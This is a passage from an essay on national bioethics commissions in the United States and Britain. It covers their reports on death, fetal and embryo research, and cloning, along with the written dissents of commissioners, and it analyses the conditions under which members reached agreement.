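| President's Commission, 1980–83 | Death; ending treatment | Close to unanimous | States changed their laws |
| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, 1988–89 | None reached | Unknown | Expired without a report |
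| Fetal tissue panel, 1988 | Transplants of tissue from aborted fetuses | 17 to 4 | Funding ban stayed until 1993 |
| Human Embryo Research Panel, 1994 | Research on embryos | Majority, with partial dissent | President and Congress blocked it |
| Radiation committee, 1994–95 | Cold War experiments on people | Nearly complete | Presidential apology |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission, 1996–2001 | Cloning; stem cells | Consensus, often after long argument | Little legislation |
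| President's Council on Bioethics, 2001–09 | Cloning | Unanimous on children, 10 to 7 on research | No federal ban on either |
| Presidential Commission, 2009–17 | New technology; research on people | Consensus | No successor |

### A standing interpreter for Belmont

The National Commission recommended a permanent ethics board for the questions it had left open, and in 1978 the department created the Ethics Advisory Board. Jonsen said twenty years later that the commissioners had wanted the board to be "the living oracle of Belmont". He argued that the Belmont Report needed a body to interpret it, much as the Constitution needs a Supreme Court to interpret its open-ended phrases. The board would take up questions that seemed irreconcilable and study them in public, even if it might not resolve them.

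He did not think the written report could do this by itself. When he spoke to a group of IRB members in Portland, many of them knew the federal regulations but nothing about the Belmont Report. He guessed that boards that did consult it applied it fairly rigidly, and he put part of the blame on the report for giving the impression that matters were settled.

The Institute of Medicine lists thirteen members of the Ethics Advisory Board, including several physicians, a department-store executive, the philosopher Sissela Bok and Richard McCormick, who had written on fetal research for the commission. The board began with in vitro fertilization, soon after the birth of the first baby conceived that way. In 1979 it found research on the procedure ethically acceptable under certain conditions, including a fourteen-day limit on growing embryos in the laboratory. It explained that "acceptable" meant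 defensible but still open to legitimate dispute, so members could sign the finding without claiming that the other side was wrong.

The board also considered fetoscopy, in which a doctor looks at the fetus through a narrow tube inserted into the womb. Investigators wanted to test its safety on women who had already decided to have abortions. The commissioners had disagreed about this kind of study and had left such studies for a national body to decide. The board recommended letting the investigators proceed, so this time the arrangement worked as the commissioners had intended.

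According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), a background paper for Congress, policymakers confused the board with the new President's Commission, which had a different job. Congress persuaded the department to divert the board's money to the commission, and the department disbanded the board in 1980. Federal rules still required the board to review any research on in vitro fertilization before the government could fund it, so nobody could get a federal grant for it. Knowing this, scientists held back more than 100 applications between 1980 and 1987.

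The department promised in 1988 to bring the board back and proposed a charter. Most commenters were in favor, but the Reagan administration left office without signing it. By 1998, Jonsen said, the board survived only "in ghostly form", as a requirement that everyone ignored. Hanna, Cook-Deegan and Nishimi, who reviewed the national bodies and their failures, wanted both a restored board and a presidential commission.

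The lapse also reopened the dispute over planned abortions, since the commissioners had agreed only on who should decide the problem cases.

### The President's Commission and the definition of death

The President's Commission covered medical practice as well as research. Jimmy Carter appointed its first eleven members and Ronald Reagan filled eight vacancies, so new members had to be persuaded to accept drafts they had not helped write. Jonsen served for most of the commission's existence, and Patricia King, who had also been on the National Commission, served for less than a year.

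The chairman, the lawyer Morris Abram, openly explained why he wanted agreement. In a passage that Benjamin quotes, Abram and Susan Wolf wrote that a commission "has only the power of persuasion". A court can act on a bare majority, but a divided commission merely lists arguments. This is a reason to seek unanimity whether or not the unanimous view is correct. Critics of the report on access to health care thought the commission had given up too much to reach unanimity. As a matter of policy, the commissioners also made few specific recommendations. The Office of Technology Assessment describes their reports as largely expressing mainstream views, which are easier to agree on than a specific rule such as a 20-week limit for fetal research.

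The commission's first great success was on the definition of death. A ventilator can keep a patient's heart beating after the whole brain has stopped working, and state laws differed on whether such a patient was alive. In 1981 the commission recommended a uniform statute under which a person is dead if either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped. The report became the basis for new laws across the country. Schwartz, in *A Broader Bioethics*, counts the 1981 report and the Belmont Report as the only two commission reports that indisputably transformed public policy.

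Doctors had debated the question for more than a decade and many already accepted the brain standard, so the commissioners were partly ratifying an existing agreement. Still, the standard's later history supports the idea that people can be surer of a verdict than of the theory behind it. The commission justified the standard by arguing that the brain integrates the body, and that without it there are only separate organs. In 2008 the President's Council found this argument weak, because some bodies on ventilators keep healing, and even growing, after the brain has died. Most members kept the standard anyway and gave a different reason for it.

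Some people also rejected the brain standard for death. New Jersey's 1991 statute makes an exception for patients whose religion does not accept it, so doctors there may declare such a patient dead only when the heart and lungs have stopped.

The commissioners had a harder task when they studied, on their own initiative, decisions to stop life-sustaining treatment. Their executive director later recalled that some members had thought it always wrong, morally and legally, for a doctor to withdraw such treatment. All of them accepted that a patient could refuse care that would not bring about a result he valued. They reasoned from that case to others, and the doubters changed their minds. The director wanted the commission to succeed, but the report also succeeded with courts and legislatures. This episode is the best evidence from any later body that discussion changed the minds of people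 who had started far apart.

### Warnock's fourteen days

Mary Warnock's committee was considering embryo research in Britain at about the same time. The government had appointed her in 1982 to lead an inquiry into fertility treatment and related research. The members were doctors, lawyers, theologians, social scientists and laypeople. They disagreed about the moral status of the embryo, but Parliament could pass only one law for everyone. Those who favored research mainly wanted scientists to learn more about infertility, miscarriage and congenital defects.

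Benjamin defines compromise as mutual concession for mutual gain, and the committee's fourteen-day limit fits this definition. Warnock explained that the committee felt bound to allow research because of its past benefits and the greater ones to come, but only at the very earliest stage.

The date has a biological basis. At about fifteen days a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. But neither side's moral view implies that date. Someone who thinks that an embryo has a right to life from conception has no reason to permit research on the tenth day. Someone who thinks that moral standing depends on the capacity to feel would choose a later limit, since a fifteen-day embryo has no nervous system. The limit was a compromise that gave each side part of what it wanted, and it was definite enough for a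 criminal law. Three of the sixteen members opposed even this much research.

Most members of the President's Commission could sign the statute on death and believe it was right, whereas many of Warnock's colleagues could sign the fourteen-day limit only as a rule for a divided country. Benjamin concludes that a compromise does not settle the question and that each party may keep trying to persuade the other.

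All the same, the limit lasted. Parliament adopted it in 1990, and many other countries copied it. It may have lasted partly because it did not restrict scientists in practice, since nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for nearly two weeks until 2016. The argument then resumed. In 2021 the main international society of stem cell researchers dropped its own ban on growing embryos past fourteen days and recommended case-by-case review instead.

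### Abortion politics in Congress and the health department

In 1985 Congress put the next American commission under its own control. It created a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, to appoint and oversee a fourteen-member Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee. Congressional leaders took almost a year to appoint the board, which took another two and a half years to appoint the committee. The committee first met in September 1988, less than a week before its authority was due to expire, and held its second meeting in February 1989.

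The senators on the board then deadlocked. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they split between supporters and opponents of abortion rights over who should chair the board. *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, by Wolf, Charo and colleagues, says the dispute was over a vacancy on the committee. Congress made most of the committee's funding conditional on ending the deadlock, and the committee expired in September 1989. *Another Bioethics Commission?*, an article on what might replace it, says it had barely begun.

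Its membership was promising. Kenneth Ryan had chaired the National Commission, James Childress had written for it, and Alexander Capron had run the staff of the President's Commission. They served alongside a Catholic priest and James Bopp, a lawyer prominent in the anti-abortion movement. Nobody knows whether this group would have agreed about fetal research, which was on its list of subjects. The equal division between the parties was intended to keep politics out, but it gave each side a veto over whether the group could meet.

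In 1987 scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) wanted to implant nerve tissue from aborted fetuses in the brains of people with Parkinson's disease. The NIH director had no ethics board to consult, so he asked the Assistant Secretary for Health, who stopped funding such transplants and told NIH to assemble a panel.

The panel's 21 members met three times in late 1988 and voted 17 to 4 that the research was acceptable public policy, with safeguards. For example, a woman had to decide on the abortion before anyone discussed donation with her, and nobody could pay her for the tissue. Members could call the research "acceptable public policy" and still think abortion wrong, because the panel argued that abortion was legal and the tissue would otherwise go to waste. The four dissenters did not accept that the research could be separated from abortion.

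An NIH advisory committee unanimously endorsed the report, and the NIH director agreed, but in November 1989 the Secretary of Health and Human Services extended the ban indefinitely. Bill Clinton, newly inaugurated, lifted it in January 1993 and told NIH to write guidelines based on the panel's report.

Congress also removed the old rule requiring the defunct board's approval, and in 1994 NIH convened a Human Embryo Research Panel of nineteen members. They recommended funding some studies of embryos left over from fertility treatment, generally within the fourteen-day limit. In a few circumstances they would also have let scientists create embryos for research. Patricia King, who was serving on at least her third such body, would not endorse creating embryos for research. Opponents complained that the panel had no member who rejected embryo research on principle.

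NIH's advisers accepted the report in December 1994. Within hours Clinton announced that the government would not pay to create embryos for research. The next Congress barred federal money for any research that destroys embryos, and Congress has renewed the ban every year since.

### Old experiments

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments agreed much more easily. Clinton appointed it in 1994 after a newspaper reported that government doctors had secretly injected hospital patients with plutonium in the 1940s. According to the journalist Alex Philippidis, the committee found that the government had supported about 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. It recommended personal apologies and compensation to subjects or their next of kin. One member, Jay Katz, added his own statement. Clinton publicly apologized on the day he received the report.

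The committee did face the difficult question of how far to judge doctors by standards they might not have known. But by 1995 no one was defending the plutonium injections, and no laboratory would lose its funding if the committee condemned them. The same was true in 2011, when the Presidential Commission investigated American researchers who had deliberately infected prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients in Guatemala with sexually transmitted diseases in the 1940s. These are paradigm cases, and any account of moral reasoning would predict agreement about them.

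### Two commissions on cloning

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission was only months old when scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. President Clinton gave it 90 days to report on cloning human beings. Its members concluded that any attempt to create a child by cloning was morally unacceptable, and recommended a law against it. They relied heavily on the danger to the child, and asked the country to keep discussing the other objections in case cloning ever became safe. Members who thought cloning intrinsically wrong could therefore agree with members who objected only to the risk, as long as cloning remained unsafe.

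Thomas Murray, one of the members, told Philippidis that "we argued about everything", including justice in international research and people's claims over their own tissue. He said they reached consensus on many issues after heated discussion. Questions connected with abortion were different, because neither side would compromise on deeply held views. Some members had pro-life sympathies, he said, but the commission had no ideological spokesman for the right-to-life position. Its 1999 report on stem cells supported federal funding for research on leftover embryos, and for obtaining the cells from them, but not for research on embryos made for the purpose. Murray conceded that a cynic could say few if any of the commission's specific recommendations became law, but he thought it had framed the debate.

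In 2001 George W. Bush replaced the previous commission with the President's Council on Bioethics. Its first chairman, Leon Kass, thought the country would understand the issues better if the Council set out the competing moral positions in full instead of pursuing consensus in the usual way. In 2002 all seventeen members who took part in its report on cloning recommended a ban on cloning to produce children. They divided over cloning for research, in which scientists would create a cloned embryo and destroy it after a few days to obtain its cells. Ten wanted a four-year moratorium and seven wanted to permit the research under regulation. The ten may have disagreed among themselves, since a moratorium can appeal both to people who want a permanent ban and to people who want more time.

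In *Free the National Bioethics Commission* (2003), the bioethicist Arthur Caplan objected that the White House had picked the chairman, staff director and members to suit the president's opposition to abortion. He also pointed out that Bush had announced his policies on cloning and stem cells without waiting for the Council's advice. Both complaints have merit, but members picked only for loyalty would not have split 10 to 7, or recommended only a moratorium when the president wanted a complete ban.

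Congress did not enact even the unanimous recommendation, a ban on cloning children that commissions under two presidents had supported. Nearly everyone in Congress also opposed cloning children, but a disagreement about embryos blocked the law. Many opponents of research cloning would not vote for a ban that left it legal, and supporters of research cloning would not vote for one that included it.

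The two bodies were closer on research cloning than their reputations suggest. Clinton's commission had also advised against federal funding for stem cell research on cloned embryos, though the Council was considering whether to make the research illegal.

### The last commission

Barack Obama's Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues began work in 2010. Christine Grady, a member, writes in *Making the Choices Necessary to Make a Difference* (2017) that it gave priority to practical, targeted recommendations. It did not address some of the most disputed subjects in medicine, such as physician-assisted death and access to health care. Grady defends limiting a single national commission to new science and technology. In its final report, *Bioethics for Every Generation*, the commission described its main tasks as democratic deliberation and ethics education.

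One of the Presidential Commission's reports showed what a standing interpreter might have done. The government wanted to know whether researchers could test an anthrax vaccine on healthy children before any attack had happened. The National Commission had foreseen something like this in its example of an approaching epidemic, and had left it to national review. In 2013 the Presidential Commission advised that such research should normally carry no more than minimal risk, and that researchers should test young adults first and then move down in age by small steps. Anything riskier would have to go through the national review that the children's regulations already required. The Presidential Commission was interpreting a 1970s rule for a case that the National Commission could only imagine, but it was a temporary body and could not keep doing so.

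The Presidential Commission held its last meeting in August 2016, and no national bioethics commission has followed it. The Dominion Post criticized the gap more than two years into Donald Trump's first term. Wolf and colleagues, a group convened by the leadership of the National Academy of Sciences, asked the Biden administration to create a new commission, citing the pandemic, climate change and artificial intelligence in medicine. The administration did not create one.

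In July 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, introduced a bill for a United States Commission on Human Dignity. It would hold hearings and advise Congress on artificial intelligence and other technologies, with particular attention to bioethics. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*, the government has no dedicated forum for such questions. The Center for Bioethics and Culture (2026), an advocacy group, praised the bill for reviving the tradition of the President's Council. Like the committee that failed in 1989, the commission would sit in the legislative branch, with members from across the political spectrum. France, by contrast, has had a permanent national ethics committee since 1983, and it has kept working under presidents of different parties.

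### Subject, membership or politics?

The subject clearly affected how far commissions agreed, but it did not decide the result by itself. American commissions agreed most easily about past abuses, and came close to unanimity on death and on a patient's refusal of treatment. Every formal split in the table concerns embryos or fetal tissue. Even in this area, though, the National Commission was nearly unanimous about lifting the moratorium on fetal research, and the Ethics Advisory Board and most of Warnock's committee arrived at the same fourteen-day limit on embryo research.

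Membership accounts for some of the difference. Clinton's commission reached a common position on stem cells, but it had no committed advocate for the right-to-life side. Bush's Council included both firm opponents and firm supporters of embryo research, and it divided. The president chose the members in both cases, so the effect of membership is hard to separate from that of politics. Kass's attitude to consensus also complicates the comparison.

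The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the first four general bodies and found that the successful ones had enough staff and money, little political interference, open procedures and some freedom over their agenda. Their members were diverse in background but "generally free of ideology". A commission whose appointers leave out ideologues will agree more often, but its agreement is weaker evidence that ideologues could have joined in.

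Politics most clearly affected the commissions before and after their discussions. Members of Congress kept one committee from doing any work, and a Secretary disregarded a vote of 17 to 4. The National Commission had been lucky in its timing and in having a law that required the department to respond to its recommendations. After the commission disbanded, however, the department began to ignore that requirement.

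Commissions also avoided some subjects on which they might have disagreed. Schwartz found that over forty years they wrote overwhelmingly about research on human beings and new biotechnology. Caplan advised any new commission to earn public trust on less contentious subjects before taking up abortion, cloning or stem cells. New York State's Task Force on Life and the Law is a standing body that dates from the 1980s and meets in private. By 1993 it had not taken up abortion, and the state had adopted all its recommendations in some form.

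## What do the written dissents show?

A commission that avoids a subject leaves no record of how its members would have disagreed. Written dissents are more useful because dissenters say which step in the majority's reasoning they reject. Members of the National Commission wrote dissents on fetal research and research involving children, and members of several later bodies also wrote dissents.

### Fetuses

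Commissioners on both sides accepted that a planned abortion does not lower a fetus's claim to protection. David Louisell thought this settled the matter. In his dissent, he proposed that researchers may do nothing to a fetus awaiting abortion that they could not do to one that will be born. He objected most to letting a national review body decide the problem cases, which he called an "escape hatch" because nobody had stated a principle for making exceptions.

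Louisell answered two arguments for treating these fetuses differently. One was that the fetus "will die anyway", but he said this argument would apply to everyone, since we all die. The other was that if a fetus has no right to life under *Roe v. Wade*, it cannot have the lesser right not to be experimented on. Louisell replied that the Supreme Court had not considered experiments, and that a woman's right to privacy was satisfied once the abortion was over and did not entitle her to have a surviving infant harmed. He thought citizens must obey a mistaken ruling in the cases it decides but should resist extending it, and he quoted Abraham Lincoln saying much the same about the *Dred Scott* decision on slavery.

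Louisell also argued that because doctors do not experiment on dying old people without their consent, they should not experiment on "the youthful dying" either. The comparison supports him on consent but less clearly on risk. An eighty-year-old with weeks to live might reasonably accept a drug that causes cancer after twenty years, because he will not live to get it. The risk to him is lower, as some of Louisell's colleagues said of the fetus. But a doctor would still need the man's consent, and a fetus cannot consent.

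Finally, Louisell argued that the research would fail even a utilitarian test, because nobody had shown that it was necessary. The commission had relied on the Battelle laboratories' survey of past research. Robert Cooke, a physician on the commission, had criticized the survey, saying that an objective study would try to disprove the need for such research.

Karen Lebacqz supported most of the report but added her own statement, and Albert Jonsen joined the part about risk. The commissioners had set no limit on risk for a fetus that was dying during or after an abortion. Lebacqz explained that they set none because such a fetus has no future that an injury could affect, so only pain can harm it, and the commission had implicitly accepted the view of several experts that it feels no pain. If the experts were wrong, she would limit the research to minimal risk. She would also let researchers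 shorten the fetus's life if that reduced its pain.

On other points, she wanted looser rules than the majority did. She thought a woman who understood the risks should be free to delay her abortion into the second trimester for research, though never past the twentieth week. Louisell feared that any such research would give scientists a vested interest in particular abortions.

Lebacqz also proposed a "principle of proximity," which holds that research is more acceptable the closer it comes to what the subject would reasonably care about. By this test, it would be better to use dying fetuses with Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder, to study that disease than to study drugs in general. Two years later the commissioners adopted a similar rule for children, though they disagreed about it.

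### Sick children

In its report on children, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects printed two explanations of its recommendations. Five members signed the first and six signed the second, with Louisell and the chairman, Kenneth Ryan, signing both. The disputed recommendation allowed a minor increase over minimal risk in research on a child's own disorder, even if the child would not benefit. The first explanation defended it by comparison with skiing and contact sports, which parents may allow. The second relied more on the idea that procedures resembling a sick child's usual treatment are "normal for these children".

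This only partly resembles Stephen Toulmin's picture of people who agree on what to do but not on why, because both groups argued from the same three principles and did not divide by religion or profession. Jonsen, who had joined the commission as a Catholic priest, and Lebacqz, who taught Christian ethics at a Protestant school, signed the same explanation as the scientists Joseph Brady and Eliot Stellar.

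Louisell, who reluctantly cast one of the nine votes for the recommendation, added a third statement. He wrote that such research could be justified, "if ever", only by an essential social need like the one that justifies drafting young men. He therefore wanted Congress to have a say, but the final text gave it one only for research too risky to fit any of the ordinary categories.

Robert Turtle, a lawyer, also began with many reservations, and he said his colleagues had accommodated all but one. For example, he had feared a "kiddie draft" in the next vaccine scare, and the notice to Congress reassured him. His remaining objection was to allowing a sick child to be exposed to more risk than a healthy one for other people's benefit.

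Turtle argued that illness is not a morally relevant reason to relax protection. A child who is already in danger through no fault of her own needs more protection, because any new risk adds to those she has. Her other safeguards may be weaker too. She may be sedated or too ill to object, and after a long hospital stay she may regard the staff almost as parents. Her parents may be exhausted and trust the doctor too much to refuse him. Turtle cited films of consent interviews that the commissioners had watched.

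Turtle also attacked each reason the majority gave. He argued that parents may let a child ski whether she is sick or healthy, so the majority's comparison to skiing cannot justify a special rule for sick children. The value of the resulting knowledge doesn't justify such a rule either, since research on healthy children is valuable too. He concluded that the majority had created "a doubly disadvantaged class of children" and violated its own principle of justice.

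Ryan replied that Turtle had misunderstood the rule. It covered only research on disorders that the subjects had, which could not use healthy children, so it would not shift research from the healthy to the sick. That answers one of Turtle's complaints, if review boards read the rule as Ryan did. But a local board could still approve a slightly higher risk to a sick child to benefit other children, while the same risk to a healthy child would need exceptional national approval. The best defense of this difference is probably Lebacqz's principle, since a child with leukemia has more reason than her healthy brother to care about leukemia research. Turtle could answer that a child may care about a disease without volunteering to be studied for it.

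Cooke's dissent was more practical. He would have accepted the same research if the children could have volunteered for themselves. He would also have accepted a parent's permission for truly slight risks, if the parent took part in the research too and could withdraw the child. He objected that the commission had neither defined a "minor" increase in risk nor given examples. He predicted that different boards would therefore allow different risks, and that the scientific panels that review federal grants would end up making the ethical decisions without public debate. Researchers could test the first prediction by sending the same proposals to many boards.

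Cooke added that the majority could appeal only to the principle of utility. He thought this showed the commission's "ethical uncertainty", though he did not call it unethical. Turtle likewise called part of the majority's reasoning "strictly utilitarian". These were serious complaints because the commission wanted to end the sacrifice of subjects for the public good.

Tom Beauchamp, the staff philosopher, later agreed with the dissenters that the majority had relied on utility. The majority's second explanation supports his view. There the majority wrote that "substantial benefit does justify" going slightly beyond minimal risk, but only within a limit it called conservative. Beauchamp doubted that the commission ever worked out how to control such reasoning, and did not believe anyone in bioethics had done so since.

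### Later dissents

The 1984 report of Mary Warnock's committee included three expressions of dissent. Three members opposed all research on human embryos. They did not claim to know when an embryo becomes a person, but thought it wrong to create something with the potential to become one and then destroy it. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but not the creation of embryos for research. Two members opposed the proposed ban on surrogacy agencies because they thought it better to license some agencies than to close off surrogacy completely.

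Patricia King, a member of the 1994 American embryo panel, took much the same position as Warnock's group of four. She was troubled that scientists would create human life solely to use it, and she doubted that society had the concepts to control where this might lead.

James Bopp and the Catholic theologian James Burtchaell, two of the four dissenters on the 1988 fetal tissue panel, argued that scientists who regularly obtained tissue from abortions would become partners in them. Supporters of the research compared the scientists to a surgeon who transplants a murder victim's organs without approving of murder. Nobody objects to the surgeon, so the dispute was over whether the comparison fits, given that the scientists would depend on a steady supply of tissue from abortions.

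Members of the President's Council on Bioethics attached personal statements to their 2002 report on cloning. Robert George and Alfonso Gómez-Lobo held that a cloned embryo is already a human being, so nobody may destroy it for research. Michael Sandel thought it deserved respect but was not a person, so scientists could use it for serious purposes.

### What the dissenters disagreed about

The table classifies each dissent by the point on which it mainly turned. Some fit more than one type.

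| Dissent | What they rejected | Main point at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Lebacqz, 1975 | No risk limit for a dying fetus | Fact: does it feel pain? |
| Warnock's two, 1984 | Ban on surrogacy agencies | Mostly fact: would licensing prevent abuse? |
| Turtle, 1977 | Extra risk for sick children | Class: are they relevantly different? |
| Fetal tissue minority, 1988 | Use of tissue from abortions | Class: is it like using a murder victim's organs? |
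| Cooke, 1977 | Extra risk for sick children | Principle: may benefit to others replace consent? |
| Warnock's four, 1984; King, 1994 | Creating embryos for research | Principle: may anyone create human life to use it? |
| Louisell, 1975 | Research before and during abortion | Moral status, and the class that follows from it |
| Warnock's three, 1984 | All embryo research | Moral status |
| Council statements, 2002 | The other side's view of research cloning | Moral status |

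Turtle's dissent is close to the opposite of what Toulmin described. Turtle accepted the commission's principles and quoted them against his colleagues, but disagreed about the case. In the fetal report, too, the members agreed on equality but disagreed about what it required.

Still, casuists can explain much of this. They hold that the hard part is deciding which clear case a new one resembles, and Turtle, Ryan and the fetal tissue panel were all arguing about that. Toulmin also said that members always knew what they disagreed about, and the dissents on children confirm it. Turtle named the one rule he rejected and explained why he thought each argument for it failed.

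Comparing cases helps much less when people disagree about moral status. George would compare the research to killing a child, and a scientist who supports it might compare it to using donated tissue. Each comparison is sound if the person making it is right about what an embryo is, so the two could compare cases indefinitely without agreeing. Louisell's dispute with his colleagues was partly of this kind. He called a fetus that had left the womb alive an infant, "however premature", and his conclusions followed easily from that.

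However, no dissenter on the National Commission appealed to religious doctrine. Louisell cited Lincoln, George Bernard Shaw and the United Nations declaration on human rights. Either doctrine mattered less than Toulmin's account suggests, or members left it out of a public document because it would not persuade others.

Dissents are also a biased sample, because commissioners seldom write one when they agree. They show which cases commissioners disagreed about but not how often. Commissioners disagreed on one out of ten recommendations about children.

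### The case for unanimity

Morris Abram and Susan Wolf argued that a commission needs near-unanimity because its only power is to persuade. They thought this need forces members to look for common ground. Members' varied backgrounds make agreement harder to reach but make legislators and the public more likely to accept the result.

The drawback is that members may agree on less than they should. Benjamin describes how the staff of the President's Commission wanted to speak of a right to health care, but most commissioners and the executive director did not. The commission settled on a weaker phrase, an obligation of society to provide access. Ronald Bayer, who reviewed the deliberations, objected that this deprived poor patients of the most effective political language they had. The philosopher Baruch Brody thought the commission should have set out the rival theories of justice and what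 each implied, and asked the country to choose.

The record only modestly supports Abram and Wolf. The health department adopted the rule on sick children although the commission had printed Cooke's and Turtle's objections beside it. It also adopted most of the fetal recommendations within three months of Louisell's dissent. But these majorities were large, and the law required the department to respond, so the commission did not depend on persuasion alone. Later bodies had less leverage, and a Secretary disregarded the fetal tissue panel's 17 to 4 vote. Unanimity did not obviously help them, since Congress never passed the ban on cloning children that every participating member of the President's Council supported.

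Dissents can also help the people who have to apply the rules. Turtle's dissent led the chairman to state in writing that the disputed rule covered only research that healthy children could not take part in. In their dissents, Cooke warned boards that "minor" had no agreed meaning, and Lebacqz identified the scientific finding that would be a reason to change the rule on dying fetuses. A unanimous report would probably have left out all three points.

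## What made convergence possible?

Members of the National Commission wrote dissents to only a few of its recommendations. The most direct evidence of why they agreed on the rest comes from a study for the Institute of Medicine, which was considering in the early 1990s whether the country needed a new bioethics commission. In *Bioethics Commissions*, Gray (1995) asked the people who had run the National Commission and the President's Commission why some of their reports had succeeded and others had failed. He had worked on the staff of the first and as a consultant to the second, and acknowledged that this had no doubt influenced his interpretation.

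### What members and staff told Gray

In spring 1993 Gray sent a questionnaire to former commissioners and to staff who had played a major role in drafting reports. Six of the nine living members of the National Commission replied, as did six of the seven staff he approached. Nine of twelve staff from the President's Commission replied, but only five of eighteen members did. Gray took the low response from members as a sign that the staff had felt the work was theirs. He also admitted that his method was unlikely to bring out the most critical views.

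He asked which reports had a critical effect on public policy, which had influenced bioethics, and which were being ignored. He then asked two pages of questions about each report, including how contentious the deliberations had been, how much the respondent had cared about the subject, and why the report had succeeded or failed.

Ten of the twelve respondents from the National Commission called the Belmont Report very successful. Nine said the same of the report on children, nine of the report on review boards, and seven of the report on fetuses. They considered three reports failures: the Special Study and the reports on freedom of information and federal health services. Several had trouble remembering them. Twelve of the fourteen respondents from the President's Commission called its report on life-sustaining treatment very successful, and nine said so of *Defining Death*. But some former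 staff still resented how the commission had produced it, and one said that "staff dissent was largely suppressed".

Gray also gave respondents a list of factors and asked which had a major positive effect on each report and which had a negative one. The table totals their answers across each commission's ten reports.

| Factor | National Commission: helped | National Commission: hurt | President's Commission: helped | President's Commission: hurt |
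|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned papers and studies | 47 | 3 | 41 | 5 |
| Staff | 44 | 6 | 56 | 5 |
| Membership | 31 | 13 | 14 | 27 |
| Public hearings | 26 | 5 | 22 | 4 |
| Wording of the assignment | 25 | 9 | 19 | 9 |
| Outside interest in the topic | 12 | 20 | 29 | 15 |
| Time limits | 4 | 25 | 4 | 27 |

The two commissions differ most on membership. Even the 14 favorable mentions for the President's Commission all came from four of its own commissioners.

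Respondents from the National Commission credited its successes to honest debate, the chairman's leadership, a determination to get the facts, and a willingness to publish dissents rather than settle for a bland consensus. They blamed its failures on subjects outside the commission's expertise, politicians and officials who mishandled good recommendations, and colleagues with personal agendas.

However, Gray asked mainly about success, not agreement. Respondents rated the reports on fetuses and children highly, even though the commissioners had to work through fundamental moral conflicts to produce them. The reports they rated as failures mostly bored them. The survey is therefore better evidence about what makes a report influential than about what makes people agree.

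### How far the comparison can go

Later commissions offer a rough test of each possible condition for agreement. A condition was not necessary if a later body agreed without it, and not sufficient if a later body had it and still split. But there have been only about ten national bodies, and they differed in many ways at once. The Institute of Medicine's *Criteria for Success* (1995) notes that even two commissions are hard to compare when they had several functions and worked at different times. These few cases can count against a condition, but they cannot prove that any condition caused agreement.

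### A limited task and a deadline

The National Commission mainly studied research on human beings. By Gray's classification, its four successful reports were all on that subject, and its three failures were on topics at the edges of it. Neither the commissioners nor the staff director took much interest in those three, and Gray concluded that every topic needs a champion. The President's Commission had a much wider mandate, which eventually covered almost every prominent question in bioethics except abortion itself. It could also add subjects, and its most successful report was on one it had added. The fetal tissue panel of 1988 considered only one kind of transplant research, yet divided 17 to 4. A narrow subject therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for convergence.

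The deadline for the fetal report probably helped. In HHS's *Patricia King*, a 2004 interview, King recalled that at first it seemed the commissioners could never agree about fetal research, and that the deadline pushed them toward consensus. Gray's respondents were far more likely to blame time limits than to credit them. Both views may be right, because a deadline can make people settle their differences and also leave them with a report they would have liked to improve. The President's Commission spent two years on its first report, on the definition of death, and came close to unanimity without that pressure.

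The commissioners also had to write recommendations that an agency could turn into rules. This kept them discussing particular kinds of research, which is where Stephen Toulmin thought they agreed most easily. But specific questions did not unite the fetal tissue panel. It had ten to answer, and most members answered them one at a time without justifying the whole. According to the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, some observers thought a common framework would have made the panel's report more persuasive. The New York State task force drafted legislation on life-sustaining treatment, and its reports caused more controversy than the President's Commission's general report on the same subject, since specific proposals are easier to oppose.

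### Shared condemnations

Everyone on the commission condemned the Tuskegee study, but later commissions agreed about death and about cloning children without any comparable scandal. The members' shared horror of Tuskegee also did not lead them to address everything wrong with it. King told HHS that they had not followed through on the questions it raised about justice. They passed the subject of minority health care to another group, which held a conference whose report is now very hard to find. King thought one reason was that, ten years after the civil rights legislation, people felt some euphoria about having ended such problems.

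The members' rejection of crude utilitarianism may have mattered more, because it ruled out the position that would have caused the most disagreement. A commissioner willing to endanger a few healthy children to save thousands would have opposed the others on report after report. King suggested that if the commission had included economists, it would have reached questions about utility much more readily.

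No later commission seems to have included a member who openly defended sacrificing research subjects, so comparing the commissions cannot show whether the absence of such a member was necessary for agreement. The cloning debate in the President's Council shows that it was not enough. Robert George and Michael Sandel could both say that nobody may sacrifice one person for the benefit of others, but they disagreed about whether an embryo is a person.

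### Eleven people over four years

The National Commission usually met once a month, on a Friday and Saturday. From the beginning, the members spent the Friday evening together, often over dinner. Apart from two who died, the same people served throughout. Gray thought they formed bonds that would be hard to match.

The commissioners also took control of their staff. The National Institutes of Health had appointed one of its officials, Charles Lowe, as executive director. Many people came to see a conflict between his job and the commission's duty to judge research that his employer paid for, and within a few months the commissioners asked him to resign. From then on, the staff wrote a draft from the transcript of each meeting and mailed it to the members ten days before the next one. The members then often went through it line by line to make sure it recorded what they had agreed. This may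 be why Jonsen remembered the commissioners writing the reports, while Tom Beauchamp remembered the staff writing them.

King thought the chairman, Kenneth Ryan, was indispensable. Ryan kept a "fractious and unwieldy group" moving in one direction, listened to everyone, and did not push his own views while chairing. The members had elected him. Jimmy Carter appointed Morris Abram to chair the President's Commission out of gratitude for Abram's help in the presidential election.

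Twenty-one people held the President's Commission's eleven seats at one time or another, and only three served from beginning to end. One staff member told Gray that it never had a "family" feeling. The staff developed the ideas and tried to persuade the commissioners to accept them, and the commissioners still came close to unanimity. A commission can therefore reach broad agreement without having a stable membership or writing its own reports.

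Such a group may do more to ensure that its members are persuaded by what they sign. Some of Gray's respondents believed that Ronald Reagan's conservative appointees had insisted on weakening the report on access to health care. The Institute of Medicine adds that several commentators noticed that the finished report's liberal premises, which the staff had written, did not match its conclusion, which reflected the views of certain conservative commissioners.

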